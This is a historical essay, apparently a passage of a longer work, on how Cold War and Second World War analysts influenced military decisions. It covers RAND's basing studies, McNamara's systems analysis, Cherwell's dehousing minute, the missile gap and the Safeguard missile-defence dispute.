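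Zarate and Sokolski report that R-290 also met some initial resistance, though they think the Base Study's success made officials less inclined to dismiss it. Many of its recommendations eventually became policy, but some took much longer than others. One reason may be that R-290 recommended dozens of changes in radar, construction, communications and daily operations, while the Base Study had concerned a single choice among basing systems. Builders, for example, had to be persuaded that underground structures could withstand far more pressure than engineers had assumed. Wohlstetter brought in an engineer, Paul Weidlinger, who designed such structures, and the Air Force later used his approach in its Minuteman missile silos.

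The best-documented delay was in adopting "Fail-Safe", a procedure for launching bombers on an uncertain warning. Bombers would fly to a set point and turn back unless ordered to continue. Under the existing procedure, they would go on to their targets unless someone recalled them, so a radio failure could start a war. SAC tested the recall procedure with ten aircraft in the autumn of 1957. None received the test message by high-frequency radio. A message on another frequency reached them only after they had carried out their simulated attacks and were on the way home. SAC adopted Fail-Safe by the spring of 1958, more than a year after the team had recommended it. The analysts had identified the problem, but SAC's own test may have done more than their recommendation to persuade its commanders.

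### The analysts' standing

Wohlstetter was a civilian analyst, a person without military rank or elected office whose standing depends on training, institution or method. He had studied mathematical logic, and had a master's degree and an unfinished doctorate. During the Second World War he managed quality control at a factory that made generators for military radios, and afterwards he worked for a company that tried to mass-produce houses. None of this would have given him authority over officers who had planned and flown bombing campaigns.

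RAND gave Albert Wohlstetter much of what he lacked. He and his colleagues could use secret information and speak to officers at Strategic Air Command and Air Force headquarters. Other RAND researchers contributed construction costs, flight paths and estimates of air defences, and a separate team led by R. L. Belzer independently confirmed the findings on the vulnerability of the home bases. Wohlstetter's team also had nearly two years to work before it issued its staff report, while the Air Force, which had requested the study, waited.

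RAND depended heavily on the Air Force. The wartime Army Air Forces had set it up in 1945, and it became an independent non-profit body in 1948. Prasad and Schneider report that the Air Force provided 95% of RAND's outside funding at the start and 68% in 1959, but that RAND could use more than a third of its capacity in the 1950s for research it chose itself. They present the Base Study as proof that RAND was independent of the Air Force's internal politics. But Vandenberg had asked for the work to go faster, and the Air Staff had taken it to the Council. If LeMay opposed the study, RAND was disagreeing with one powerful part of the Air Force while another part supported it, which is easier than disagreeing without support.

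Access and a powerful sponsor had not been enough to make an earlier RAND project influential. A team under the mathematician Edwin Paxson had looked for the best way to bomb the Soviet Union, using advanced computing to consider some 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers. Prasad and Schneider say that war planners found the work of little use. The team sought only the most damage at the least cost, which led to simplistic and misleading conclusions. Wohlstetter's team also compared costs, but for a few systems that officers could recognise. It varied the assumed Soviet attack and showed how the preferred system would fit the bases already planned.

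Two projects are too few to establish which of these differences mattered most, especially since the Base Study also had better timing, with the Soviet stockpile growing during the work. They are also too few to establish how often analysis changes military plans. Writers remember the Base Study largely because the Air Force accepted it, and an equally careful study that arrived after the bases had been built might be little known today.

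## Systems analysis in McNamara's Pentagon, 1961–1969

Wohlstetter's team had to persuade the Air Force from outside, and many RAND analysts had less success. In *Oral History Transcript*, Alain Enthoven (1968) recalled that by 1959, as a young economist at RAND, he felt that he and his colleagues were doing good studies that ended up in the files. He complained to Charles Hitch, who suggested that he take a year's leave and see the Pentagon. Enthoven went in the spring of 1960. After winning that year's election, John F. Kennedy chose Robert McNamara as Secretary of Defense. McNamara made Hitch the department's comptroller, and Hitch asked Enthoven to help him reform how the department chose its forces.

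The analysts now worked for McNamara, who made the decisions, so they no longer had to struggle to get his attention. But this makes their influence harder to judge, because a secretary of defense can also ask his staff for numbers that support what he already wants.

### How the figures reached the President

Enthoven said in a later interview that before 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, set military requirements without considering costs, while the comptroller considered only money. The secretary of defense therefore received a list of forces and a separate budget, with nothing to show what each force cost. The budget listed types of spending, such as personnel and procurement, so it did not show how much the country spent on a mission such as nuclear retaliation.

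Hitch's planning, programming and budgeting system linked military planning to the budget. Planners stated what a mission required. Programmers then grouped all the forces that served it, whichever service owned them, and projected their costs over several years. The next year of that programme became the budget request to Congress. Under this system, the Navy's Polaris missile submarines competed for the same money as the Air Force's Minuteman missiles and bombers.

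Enthoven's group, the Systems Analysis Office, made the comparisons. It began inside the comptroller's office in 1961 and became a separate office in 1965, when Enthoven was an assistant secretary. He described systems analysis as reducing an aim to something measurable, finding the possible ways to achieve it, and choosing the one that achieves most for the money. Earlier secretaries had received one agreed recommendation, but Enthoven wanted the secretary to see several alternatives and the cost of each. He also wanted everyone concerned to be able to check the assumptions. Yet he advised McNamara not to demand all the services' studies, because he feared the services would then distort them. McNamara demanded them anyway and told his staff to keep them honest.

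A cost comparison in the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* for the fiscal 1968 budget illustrates the method. Over ten years, each thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million on Minuteman and $14.2 million on Polaris, or $6.2 million and $31.8 million counting only payload that is on alert and reliable. A heavy Soviet attack would destroy most of the Minuteman silos but none of the submarines at sea, which raises the cost of each surviving thousand pounds to $62 million for Minuteman and leaves Polaris at $31.8 million. Polaris is therefore the better buy if less than about a fifth of the Minuteman force would survive (6.2 / 31.8 = 0.195).

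McNamara sent such figures to the President in annual draft memoranda, which mattered because Enthoven had only two real conversations with Lyndon Johnson. The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) compared the five-year cost of the services' proposals, $50.5 billion, with that of McNamara's, $27.3 billion. McNamara rejected a new bomber, a new interceptor aircraft and a large missile defence system, and kept the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles.

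The $23 billion gap overstates what the analysts achieved, because a service has good reason to ask for more than it expects to get. The plan already approved is a fairer baseline, and McNamara's recommendation cost about 4% more than that plan over the four years that both covered. In 1965, at least, the memorandum helped him refuse increases rather than make cuts.

### The assured destruction table

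McNamara gave the nuclear forces two purposes. The first was assured destruction, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after a surprise first strike. The second was damage limiting, which meant reducing the harm to the United States if war came. Assured destruction had priority, so the Pentagon had to decide how much damage was enough.

Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith described the answer in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises. Officials decided that American forces should be able to destroy 20% to 25% of the Soviet population and 50% of Soviet industry. The Systems Analysis Office estimated what retaliation would do if a given number of warheads, each equivalent to one megaton, reached their targets:

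| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (about 37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| Added by the second hundred | 6 points | 13 points |

The second hundred warheads would kill only 40% as many people as the first hundred and destroy only 22% as much industry. Returns fall because an attacker who wants to do the most damage hits the largest cities first. Enthoven later called this a "flat-of-the-curve" argument in *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, a 1980s American Heritage interview. As spending rises, the number of targets destroyed levels off because the missiles have already hit all the worthwhile ones.

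A hundred warheads already exceed the industrial half of the criterion, so the population half determines the requirement. Linear interpolation between the two rows gives about 183 warheads for 20% of the population. Reaching 25% would take more than 267, because beyond 200 each additional hundred adds less than six percentage points. If McNamara had chosen 15%, 100 would have been enough. The curve gives no reason to prefer one of these percentages to another. Enthoven and Smith acknowledged this when they called the criterion a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense", which the President and Congress accepted. McNamara wrote in 1965 that the government "cannot and need not state with precision" how much destruction would deter an attack.

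But once officials had accepted such a percentage, the curve made a much larger force hard to justify. An officer who wanted thousands more missiles to threaten Soviet cities had to explain what they would hit. McNamara made the argument publicly in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, saying that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet Union's population and half its industry.

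The limit was looser than it appears, because the table shows only the warheads that reach their targets, and the government had to buy many more. Suppose, using invented rates, that 400 must reach their targets, half the force survives a Soviet attack, 80% of the survivors work and 80% of those get past the defences. The government would then need 1,250 warheads. If only a quarter of the force survived, it would need 2,500, even though the curve had not changed.

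Pessimism about survival and Soviet defences could therefore justify weapons that the curve seemed to rule out. In 1965 McNamara paid special attention to the possibility that the Soviet Union would combine accurate multiple-warhead missiles with missile defences, a greater threat than the intelligence estimates projected. He thought this unlikely, but he continued development of the Poseidon submarine missile partly as a precaution. The next memorandum recommended deploying Poseidon with multiple warheads and fitting multiple warheads to 400 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Minuteman force became able to carry more warheads without any increase in the number of missiles.

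### Where the criterion came from

William Kaufmann, a RAND strategist who advised McNamara, said in 1996 that assured destruction was primarily "a device to try to fend off the Air Force". He also called it "a white lie". In a speech at Ann Arbor in June 1962, McNamara had set out a policy of attacking Soviet military forces and sparing cities. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), Strategic Air Command responded by asking for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and McNamara kept asking Kaufmann what the ceiling was. The policy had no ceiling, because every new Soviet silo would be another target. Threatening cities instead made it possible to set one, because the Soviet Union could not build cities as fast as silos.

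Neither account attributes the 20% to 25% to a calculation. Enthoven and Smith treat it as a judgment about what would deter the Soviet Union, whereas Kaufmann treats it as a way to stop budget requests. The order of events supports Kaufmann's account, since McNamara was looking for a ceiling before he had the number. But Kaufmann was speaking more than thirty years later, and the magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force. McNamara may also have had both motives, believing that the threat to cities would deter an attack and being glad that it cost less than the alternative.

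The doctrine seems to have had much more influence on how many weapons the United States bought than on where it aimed them. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of SAC, told the magazine, "We never targeted cities," and said that the Air Force's philosophy had always been to attack the enemy's forces. Many of those targets were near cities, however, so attacking them would still have killed tens of millions of civilians.

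Payne (2010), in *How Much is Enough?*, objects that the formula gives deterrence "apparent mathematical precision" when no number of weapons deters predictably. Whether a threat works depends on the opponent's values, intentions and willingness to take risks, which differ between countries and change over time. Payne wants a more varied nuclear arsenal, but one can accept his objection without sharing that goal. Analysts could use data on weapons effects and population distribution to estimate how many people an attack would kill, but they had no comparable way to estimate whether the prospect of losing 20% of the population would restrain a Soviet leader in a crisis.

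### The B-70 and its successor

The B-70 was a bomber designed to fly higher and faster than its predecessors. Enthoven told American Heritage that General Curtis LeMay and other Air Force leaders wanted it because they had learned throughout their careers that such bombers escaped enemy fighters. Enthoven and his colleagues opposed it mainly on the basis of RAND's earlier studies of strategic air power. Like the bombers in the Base Study, B-70s would be concentrated on a few airfields where missiles could destroy them. They would also be vulnerable to surface-to-air missiles and would cost far more than ballistic missiles. The Air Force replied that it could launch bombers on a warning and recall them if the warning was false. Enthoven thought this presented a weakness as a strength, because the bombers were so vulnerable on the ground that they would have to take off on a doubtful warning.

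The Air Force eventually lost the argument. According to Enthoven, the administration decided right at its start to speed up Polaris and Minuteman and retire the B-47s. The analysts therefore probably influenced these decisions more through ideas they brought from RAND than through the new office's calculations. Enthoven was also on the winning side, and Air Force officers might dispute his claim that the service responded mainly with political pressure.

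The reasoning on the next bomber, the Advanced Manned Strategic Aircraft, is more fully recorded. Developing and deploying 200 of them would have cost $8.9 billion. The 1965 memorandum compared bombers with additional missiles as insurance against missiles working less well than expected. Against existing Soviet air defences, bombers were the cheaper insurance only if missiles proved less than about 50% as effective as planned. Against improved defences, the threshold fell to about 30%.

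McNamara declined to start full development of the large bomber, but he recommended 210 FB-111s, smaller bombers based on an existing fighter, because even a modest bomber force would make the Soviet Union pay for two kinds of defence. His decision only delayed the large bomber. By the time of the American Heritage interview there was a B-1, which Enthoven called "today's version" of the B-70.

### The price of limiting damage

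Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer and analyst, studied how best to divide money among the means of limiting damage from a Soviet attack. His memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008), includes a graph of how many Americans would survive at different levels of investment in missile defence. Kent also helped with the memoranda to the President, so the analysis in them came from the military as well as from civilians.

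The 1965 memorandum addressed a similar question. The table combines its cost estimates for 1966–75, which include the cost of the forces needed for assured destruction, with its estimates of American deaths in 1975 if the Soviet Union struck first.

| American programme | Soviet response | Total cost | American deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured destruction and approved civil defence | None | $18.2 billion | 130–135 million |
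| Assured destruction and full fallout shelters | None | $20.4 billion | 110–115 million |
| Assured destruction and defences for 47 cities | None | $52.5 billion | 50–80 million |
| Assured destruction and defences for 47 cities | Much larger forces | $60.8 billion | 75–100 million |

The last two rows contain McNamara's main argument. If the United States defended its cities and the Soviet Union built more missiles in response, the United States would spend another $8.3 billion and lose 20 to 25 million more people than it had planned for. McNamara added that the Soviet Union could offset American defences for substantially less than they cost. In the next year's memorandum, he rejected a major damage-limiting force as very expensive and probably infeasible.

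Even after the Soviet response, the defences would save 30 million to 60 million people compared with the first row, at an extra cost of $42.6 billion. At the midpoint of 45 million, this is less than $1,000 per life if war occurs. If the chance of war is 1%, it is about $95,000 for each life the defences could be expected to save. The table contains no probability of war, so it cannot show whether the defences were worth their price. McNamara could still reasonably reject them on the judgment that the Soviet Union might respond even more strongly than in the table and that the untested technology might not work as designed.

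McNamara's decision on shelters is harder to explain from these figures. The full shelter programme would cost an extra $2.2 billion and save about 20 million people if war occurred, or one for every $110. If he had decided by lives saved per dollar, he would have started with that programme, but he recommended only an extension of the approved civil defence programme.

Analysis did change what officials argued about. McNamara told Enthoven and the Secretary of the Army to go through their conflicting calculations on missile defence and either agree or write down exactly where they differed. They seemed at first to have dozens of disagreements. Enthoven recalled that most of these made little difference to the result, while the Soviet reaction, which mattered a great deal, had received very little attention. The dispute over missile defence continued and peaked in 1969, after McNamara had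 left.

### Did the strategists matter?

The historian Bruce Kuklick doubts that most Cold War strategists had much effect. His *Blind Oracles* (2006) studies RAND, a group of scholars at Harvard, and academics who became presidential advisers. According to his publisher, he argues that many brilliant thinkers provided, "at best, a rationale for policies adopted for political reasons". Those who did have influence, such as Henry Kissinger, understood politics and power. Publishers Weekly judged that Kuklick reinforced the usual view more than he overturned it, while a review from the Independent Institute credited him with destroying long-held beliefs about the importance of academic thought.

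Kaufmann's account of assured destruction fits Kuklick's thesis well, since McNamara wanted a limit and his advisers found a doctrine that supplied one. But *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, uses Kaufmann's career to argue the reverse. Kaufmann worked for seven defence secretaries and drafted many of their speeches and memoranda, and Li concludes that he and the other civilians "fundamentally reshaped" how the Pentagon made policy. His long service is good evidence that secretaries found him useful but weaker evidence that he changed their minds, because a ghost-writer can spend years putting other people's decisions into words.

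Li also answers the journalist Fred Kaplan, who argued in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) that the strategists relied too heavily on calculations about nuclear war, for which they had very little data. Even if Kaplan is right, the strategists could still have been very influential, since a government can follow bad advice. Li replies that Kaufmann, at least, was realistic. Kaufmann doubted that anyone could sensibly fight a nuclear war and wanted the money spent on conventional forces.

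The details of the budget offer a better reply to Kuklick. A politician who wants to hold down military spending still has to choose between submarines, silos and bombers. Judging by the memoranda, the analysts probably had more influence on what McNamara bought under his spending ceiling than on his decision to have one. Even this is uncertain, because the memoranda record the reasons McNamara gave the President, and he may have had others.

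One of Enthoven's civilian studies shows how easily an analyst can get too much credit for an outcome. Coal producers and railways wanted tighter limits on oil imports, which they said would create jobs in Appalachia. Enthoven's team found that each job would cost electricity users in the Northeast at least $12,000 a year. The government did not tighten the limits, but the team had also found that nuclear power would soon make the question irrelevant, and Enthoven thought this was probably why.

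### Backlash and Vietnam

The analysts made enemies in the services and in Congress. The Air Force took its case for the B-70 to its congressional supporters, and members whose districts stood to lose a base or a factory also had reason to resist. Enthoven recalled trying to close old forts in South Dakota over the objections of local shopkeepers, who wrote to their senators. He concluded that there was "no powerful interest group in favor of cost effectiveness" in defence. People who wanted a smaller or larger military budget cared little how the Pentagon spent it.

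The office's power therefore depended heavily on the secretary it served. In 1968, the year McNamara left, the Joint Chiefs agreed on a set of forces that would have cost $110 billion, although the administration had asked Congress for only about $80 billion the year before. Enthoven recalled that Richard Nixon then came into office promising to "root out the whiz-kid approach from the Pentagon", which Enthoven took to mean returning decisions to the military.

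Some of the office's findings did not last either. Official comparisons credited the Soviet army with about 175 divisions and the American army with 16, although the Soviet army had only about twice as many soldiers. This implies about 11,400 soldiers per Soviet division and 62,500 per American one. When Enthoven's analysts counted soldiers and weapons instead of divisions, they found that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had about the same number of soldiers in central Europe. Twenty years later, American Heritage's interviewer asked him how this result had been lost. He blamed the military habit of counting divisions and the belief that overestimating an enemy is safer and helps to get more forces.

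American commanders in Vietnam produced many statistics. The best known is the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported. Units had reason to inflate it, and even an accurate count would not have shown who controlled the countryside. Enthoven said that General William Westmoreland, the American commander, had no serious interest in finding out which operations worked, and compared him to a surgeon who would rather not know. Enthoven's own work on the war included roughly monthly trips to Hawaii in 1966, which dealt with whether factories were making enough bombs and not with whether the bombing was effective.

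## Influential calculations that were wrong or disputed

Some military calculations became influential with much less checking than Wohlstetter's Base Study received. A 1942 British estimate of bomb damage and American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers around 1960 were several times too high, yet both helped people who wanted more weapons. In 1969 Wohlstetter joined a dispute over missile defence in which the two sides had different numbers and neither persuaded the other.

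### The dehousing minute

On 30 March 1942 Lord Cherwell, the physicist who advised Winston Churchill on science and statistics, sent him a short memo about bombing German towns. The official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland 1961), reproduces it in full. Cherwell wanted to destroy houses because he believed that people minded losing their home more than losing friends or even relatives. The plan became known as "dehousing".

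He began with German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns, where one ton of bombs had demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless. A British bomber could expect to fly about 14 missions in its lifetime and carry about three tons on each, or roughly 40 tons in all. Each bomber would therefore make 4,000 to 8,000 Germans homeless. Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs landed on built-up areas, the total would be

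10,000 × 40 × ½ = 200,000 tons

If each ton of bombs made 100 to 200 people homeless, the bombing would make 20 to 40 million people homeless in total. Germany's 58 largest towns had 22 million inhabitants, so Cherwell concluded that most of them, about a third of all Germans, would lose their homes. He wrote that there "seems little doubt that this would break the spirit of the people."

The upper figure is nearly twice the population of the towns. Cherwell had assumed that 40 tons do 40 times the damage of one ton. Webster and Frankland point out that this does not necessarily follow. Later bombs often hit ruins. If each ton instead destroys the homes of a constant share of the people who still have them, 200,000 tons would leave between 60% and 84% of the 22 million people in the towns homeless. That is still a majority, so the conclusion could hold despite this error.

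Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who had advised the government on air defence before the war, found larger errors in the inputs:

| | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers available by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons carried to Germany | 400,000 | About 200,000 |
| Share landing on built-up areas | 50% | 25% |
| Tons landing on built-up areas | 200,000 | 50,000 |

The official production programme gave Bomber Command only 8,115 aircraft, and Tizard knew from experience that factories delivered at most 85% of such targets. He also noted that if every bomber flew its 14 missions in the period, all of them would be gone by the end, and the force would be no larger than at the start. He thought crews would find the towns harder to hit than Cherwell supposed, because their radio navigation aid, Gee, had a limited range and he did not expect new radar aids until April 1943.

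Tizard thought that 50,000 tons would be "most damaging" but not decisive. He mainly worried that Britain might meanwhile lose the war in other ways, particularly at sea, for lack of aircraft. Cherwell replied that he had used a round 10,000 partly "to save the Prime Minister the trouble of making arithmetical calculations". He expected "catastrophic" effects even on Tizard's figures. Neither man knew how much destruction would make Germany surrender, so correcting the tonnage could not settle whether to drop the bombs.

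The physicist Patrick Blackett, who directed operational research at the Admiralty, also thought the estimate far too high. The novelist and former official C. P. Snow made the quarrel famous in his book *Science and Government*. According to Snow, Tizard found Cherwell's estimate five times too high, Blackett six times, and the postwar bombing survey ten times. Tizard's memorandum implies a factor of four, so Snow's factors are probably approximate.

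The United States Strategic Bombing Survey later estimated that bombing made 7.5 million Germans homeless during the whole war. This was well under half the number Cherwell had expected by mid-1943, and it took a much greater weight of bombs than he had assumed. His error about morale was worse. Germans met the bombing with what Webster and Frankland call "extraordinary resilience and determination", which even Tizard had not fully foreseen.

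### Access and an existing policy

Cherwell had much better access to Churchill than Tizard did. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of his papers (2024), the work of Cherwell's Statistical Section reached the Prime Minister as a personal minute, often with a recommendation or a draft for Churchill to sign. Churchill circulated the dehousing minute to the Cabinet's Defence Committee on 9 April. Tizard sent his criticism to Cherwell and to Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air minister. Sinclair and Sir Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, had already told Churchill that they found Cherwell's calculations "simple, clear and convincing", though they listed four conditions for success, including that bombers survive 13 or 14 missions and that half the bombs hit their targets.

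Cherwell did not invent the policy. The Defence Committee had approved the principle of bombing whole urban areas in 1941, the Air Staff had worked out the plan by the end of that year, and on 14 February 1942 Bomber Command received a directive to carry it out. But the Command's aircraft could still have been diverted to other uses. Sir Stafford Cripps, a senior minister, had told Parliament that the government was reviewing the bombing policy, the Navy wanted more bombers for the war at sea, and the Chiefs of Staff could not agree. Webster and Frankland conclude that Cherwell added little that was new but "did much to insure the concept of strategic bombing in its hour of crisis".

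The argument continued after the minute. In April the government asked a judge, John Singleton, to estimate what bombing would achieve over the next 6, 12 and 18 months. He could not decide which of the conflicting estimates of German damage to British production was right, so he had no benchmark for the damage Britain might do. The head of the Navy quoted Singleton's report to support using more aircraft at sea, and Portal replied that the report proved nothing.

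Ten days after Singleton reported, about a thousand bombers attacked Cologne and heavily damaged about a third of the city. In September Churchill ordered Bomber Command to grow from 32 operational squadrons to 50. Webster and Frankland attribute this expansion to the Command's successes that year and better news from the wider war. Cherwell's figures probably helped protect the force until it had results to show, but the raids seem to have done more to secure its expansion.

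### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and within weeks it launched the first two satellites. In an internal history, the CIA (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy to the special intelligence estimate that followed. Analysts judged in that estimate that the Soviet test programme had "an extremely high priority", but they knew very little about how many missiles would follow.

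In February 1960, at the height of the missile gap controversy, the intelligence estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (State Department, 1960) predicted that the Soviet Union would have 35 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 a year later. In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department, 1961) made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. The earlier forecast for 1961 was therefore roughly 6 to 20 times too high. Satellite photographs were an important part of the new evidence, though the CIA also credits agents and intercepted communications.

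Some analysts had doubted the high figure much earlier. In February 1960, a working group from the armed services and intelligence agencies began looking for Soviet missile sites. By April it had concluded that the only operational one was at Tyuratam, the test range, and an officer briefed the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. The agencies then re-examined all their evidence for the next annual estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (State Department). This work was secret, so voters could not take it into account in the presidential election that November.

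John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap, the claim that the Eisenhower administration had let the Soviet Union get ahead. According to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, Dulles told Kennedy about the differing estimates in July 1960. *Missile gap*, a similar encyclopedia article, reports that Kennedy kept making the claim and that historians debate whether he ignored the truth because the issue was so useful to him. Both sources are weak. Kennedy also could not have learned which estimate was right just from hearing that analysts disagreed. The issue clearly gave him a theme, but nobody can show that it decided the election, because he won by such a small margin that many other things could have done so.

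The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, concedes that the estimates "contributed to" the crisis but denies that they caused it. It attributes the crisis to Soviet missile tests and space flights, and to their influence on analysts, politicians and the public. The CIA was defending its record, but the argument is reasonable. Soviet satellites could have raised both the forecasts and the demand for missiles, even if few politicians relied on the forecasts.

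There is better evidence that forecasts affected how many weapons the United States bought. The Kennedy administration cannot have decided early on to speed up Polaris and Minuteman only because McNamara believed a missile gap already existed. He and his deputy found no Soviet launchers in satellite photographs they examined in January 1961, and in February he said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build the missiles.

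McNamara explained the decision in his 1967 speech on mutual deterrence. In 1961, he said, the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles, but it had the factories to build many more, and American planners had to insure against the possibility that it would. He admitted that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. Decision-makers rarely say so plainly what they would have done with a different forecast. McNamara was speaking six years later and wanted to discourage a further arms race, which may have affected his account. Still, it explains why the satellite photographs did not stop the build-up, since they showed only the launchers that existed in 1961 and McNamara was buying weapons to face the Soviet force of several years later.

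### The Safeguard dispute

*Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty, 1972) traces how the United States repurposed a missile defence system planned against China. At a White House meeting in January 1967, all the past and current presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors advised against a nationwide defence against Soviet missiles, although a minority favoured a small system against China. That September, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara announced such a system, called Sentinel. The public objected when the Army began to acquire land for it near Boston, Chicago and other cities. In March 1969 President Richard Nixon announced Safeguard, which regrouped essentially the same radars and interceptor missiles around American Minuteman silos to defend them against a Soviet attack.

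The case for Safeguard relied on a forecast that large Soviet SS-9 missiles would threaten Minuteman by the mid-1970s. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in December 1971 that the administration had assumed the Soviet Union would build 50 SS-9s a year until it had 420, each carrying three warheads that could strike separate targets, for a total of 1,260. In May 1969 John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, used 500 missiles and 1,500 warheads instead. According to The Press' *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969), he said that possibly "fewer than 100" of more than 1,000 American missiles would survive.

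Wohlstetter supported Safeguard and estimated that about 5% of the missiles would survive a Soviet attack. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who opposed it, estimated 25%. The results depended on the number of Soviet warheads, their explosive power and accuracy, how much blast the silos could withstand, and Soviet tactics. Doty says both men would have reached the same answer from the same assumptions, since the calculation required only high-school mathematics.

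Wohlstetter's most disputed assumption was reprogramming, in which the attacker replaces missiles that fail with others aimed at the same targets. A simplified example shows its effect. Suppose that 1,260 warheads attack 1,000 silos and 80% of them work, which is an invented rate. A working warhead destroys its silo 95% of the time, the chance that Doty attributes to Wohlstetter. With perfect reprogramming, the 1,008 working warheads are just enough to hit every silo, and about 5% of the silos survive. Without it, 260 silos have two warheads aimed at them and 740 have one. Each warhead then has a 76% chance of success (0.80 × 0.95), so the number of survivors is

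740 × 0.24 + 260 × 0.24² ≈ 193

| Failed missiles replaced? | Chance that a working warhead destroys its silo | Silos that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 95% | 5% |
| No | 95% | 19% |
| No | 87% | 25% |

The example shows how two modest changes can produce a fivefold difference, though it does not reproduce either man's full calculation. Rathjens said he knew of no reason to believe that the Soviet Union used such a technique, and he did not think the United States did either. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised the President and the Pentagon, agreed that the technique was possible in principle. But in a letter in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), he noted that the Pentagon had rejected a similar proposal for Minuteman and that an SS-9 might need hours of adjustment before it could attack new targets. He thought a Soviet planner would find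 it simpler to build enough missiles to aim two warheads at each silo.

The opponents also had objections to Safeguard that did not depend on this argument. According to Doty, they accepted that Minuteman would eventually become vulnerable, perhaps in a decade, but argued that enough submarines and bombers would survive to devastate the Soviet Union. They also argued that Safeguard would not protect the silos, because enough Minutemen would survive an attack by a few SS-9s without a defence, and an attack by many would overwhelm it. Garwin added that the attackers could destroy the two radars on which the defence depended. Doty thought that Safeguard worked best against almost exactly the 500 missiles that its supporters had assumed, and that the Soviet Union could defeat it by waiting until it had more. If they were right, Safeguard would remove so little of the risk that, in terms of the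 decision threshold, even certainty that the threat was real would not justify its cost.

In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on the critical vote, and the administration won by 51 to 50. By then almost every expert had taken a side, so a senator could find a reputable scientist to support either vote. There is no sign that the 5% or the 25% figure decided the outcome. The opponents' wider case seems to have had more effect. The Senate had not seriously challenged the military on such a question for a generation. In 1970 Senator John Stennis led the move to cut the part of Safeguard meant to defend the whole country, and Doty credits the critics with persuading him that it had serious shortcomings.

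Wohlstetter and Foster were right that the Soviet threat would grow, but they expected it too soon. In April 1972 FAS, which opposed missile defence, noted that the Soviet Union had not yet held any known test of separately aimed warheads and was slowing its construction of land-based missiles. The tests came in 1973.

### The professional inquiry

Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to investigate how his opponents had conducted the debate. Operations research is the use of mathematics to improve military or business operations. The society appointed a committee of six specialists in late 1969. In its report, published in September 1971, the committee vindicated Wohlstetter's calculations and criticised Rathjens for errors and biased assumptions. Five of the society's twelve council members objected to the society acting as a court.

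Nobody disputes that Rathjens made some small errors, but critics objected that the committee had chosen the question on which Wohlstetter was strongest. It concentrated on whether Minuteman was vulnerable and spent less than two pages on whether Safeguard was the right response. Douglas Brooks, an operations analyst, called this a "professional misjudgment of the first magnitude" and wished the society had condemned both sides for asking the wrong question. Leslie Edie, the society's vice president, replied that the committee knew its task was narrow and that a study of all American defences would have been far beyond its means.

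They also disagreed about the society's authority. Doty reports that none of the six scientists the committee criticised belonged to the society, and that at least one learned of the investigation only when he received the report. Garwin compared the inquiry to a court without rules or safeguards. Edie thought membership was irrelevant, since statisticians can criticise the methods of people who do not call themselves statisticians. His argument is a good defence of criticism in general, but it does not explain why only one side's supporters escaped severe judgment, or why the accused had so little chance to respond.

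The committee was also inconsistent about who had to prove what, and when there is so little evidence, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose. It let Wohlstetter assume reprogramming because he had not claimed that either country could do it yet. It was stricter with the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who opposed Safeguard and had questioned whether Soviet submarines could keep Minuteman in its silos by exploding warheads overhead while other missiles attacked the bombers. The committee required sceptics like him to consider all reasonable versions of this tactic and show that none would work.

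Readers' opinions of the report mostly followed their opinions of Safeguard. Among the people Doty knew who understood the subject well, every opponent of missile defence criticised the report and all but one supporter approved of it. Doty sympathised with the opponents, but he admits that some experienced policymakers from other fields found the case against Rathjens and his colleagues strong. *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a later retrospective, calls the 1969 debate "salutary" because it was the first to explore such technical arguments fully in public.

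Doty suggested that congressional committees hire small, balanced groups of scientists to question expert witnesses and settle misunderstandings before a hearing. These groups might have cleared up the misread graphs and differing inputs, but they could not have supplied the missing evidence. In the Second World War, operations researchers could measure where bombs fell and correct their assumptions. Nobody had such data for a nuclear war, so analysts relied on assumptions, and faster computers let them do more elaborate calculations without knowing any more about such a war.

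### What better figures would have changed

Accuracy mattered most for the missile gap. McNamara bought missiles partly to match a projected Soviet force, so an overestimate led him to buy too many. Cherwell favoured bombing even on Tizard's lower figures, and the Air Staff had wanted the offensive before Cherwell wrote his minute. A more accurate estimate of the damage might have got the Navy more aircraft, but it probably would not have stopped the bombing.

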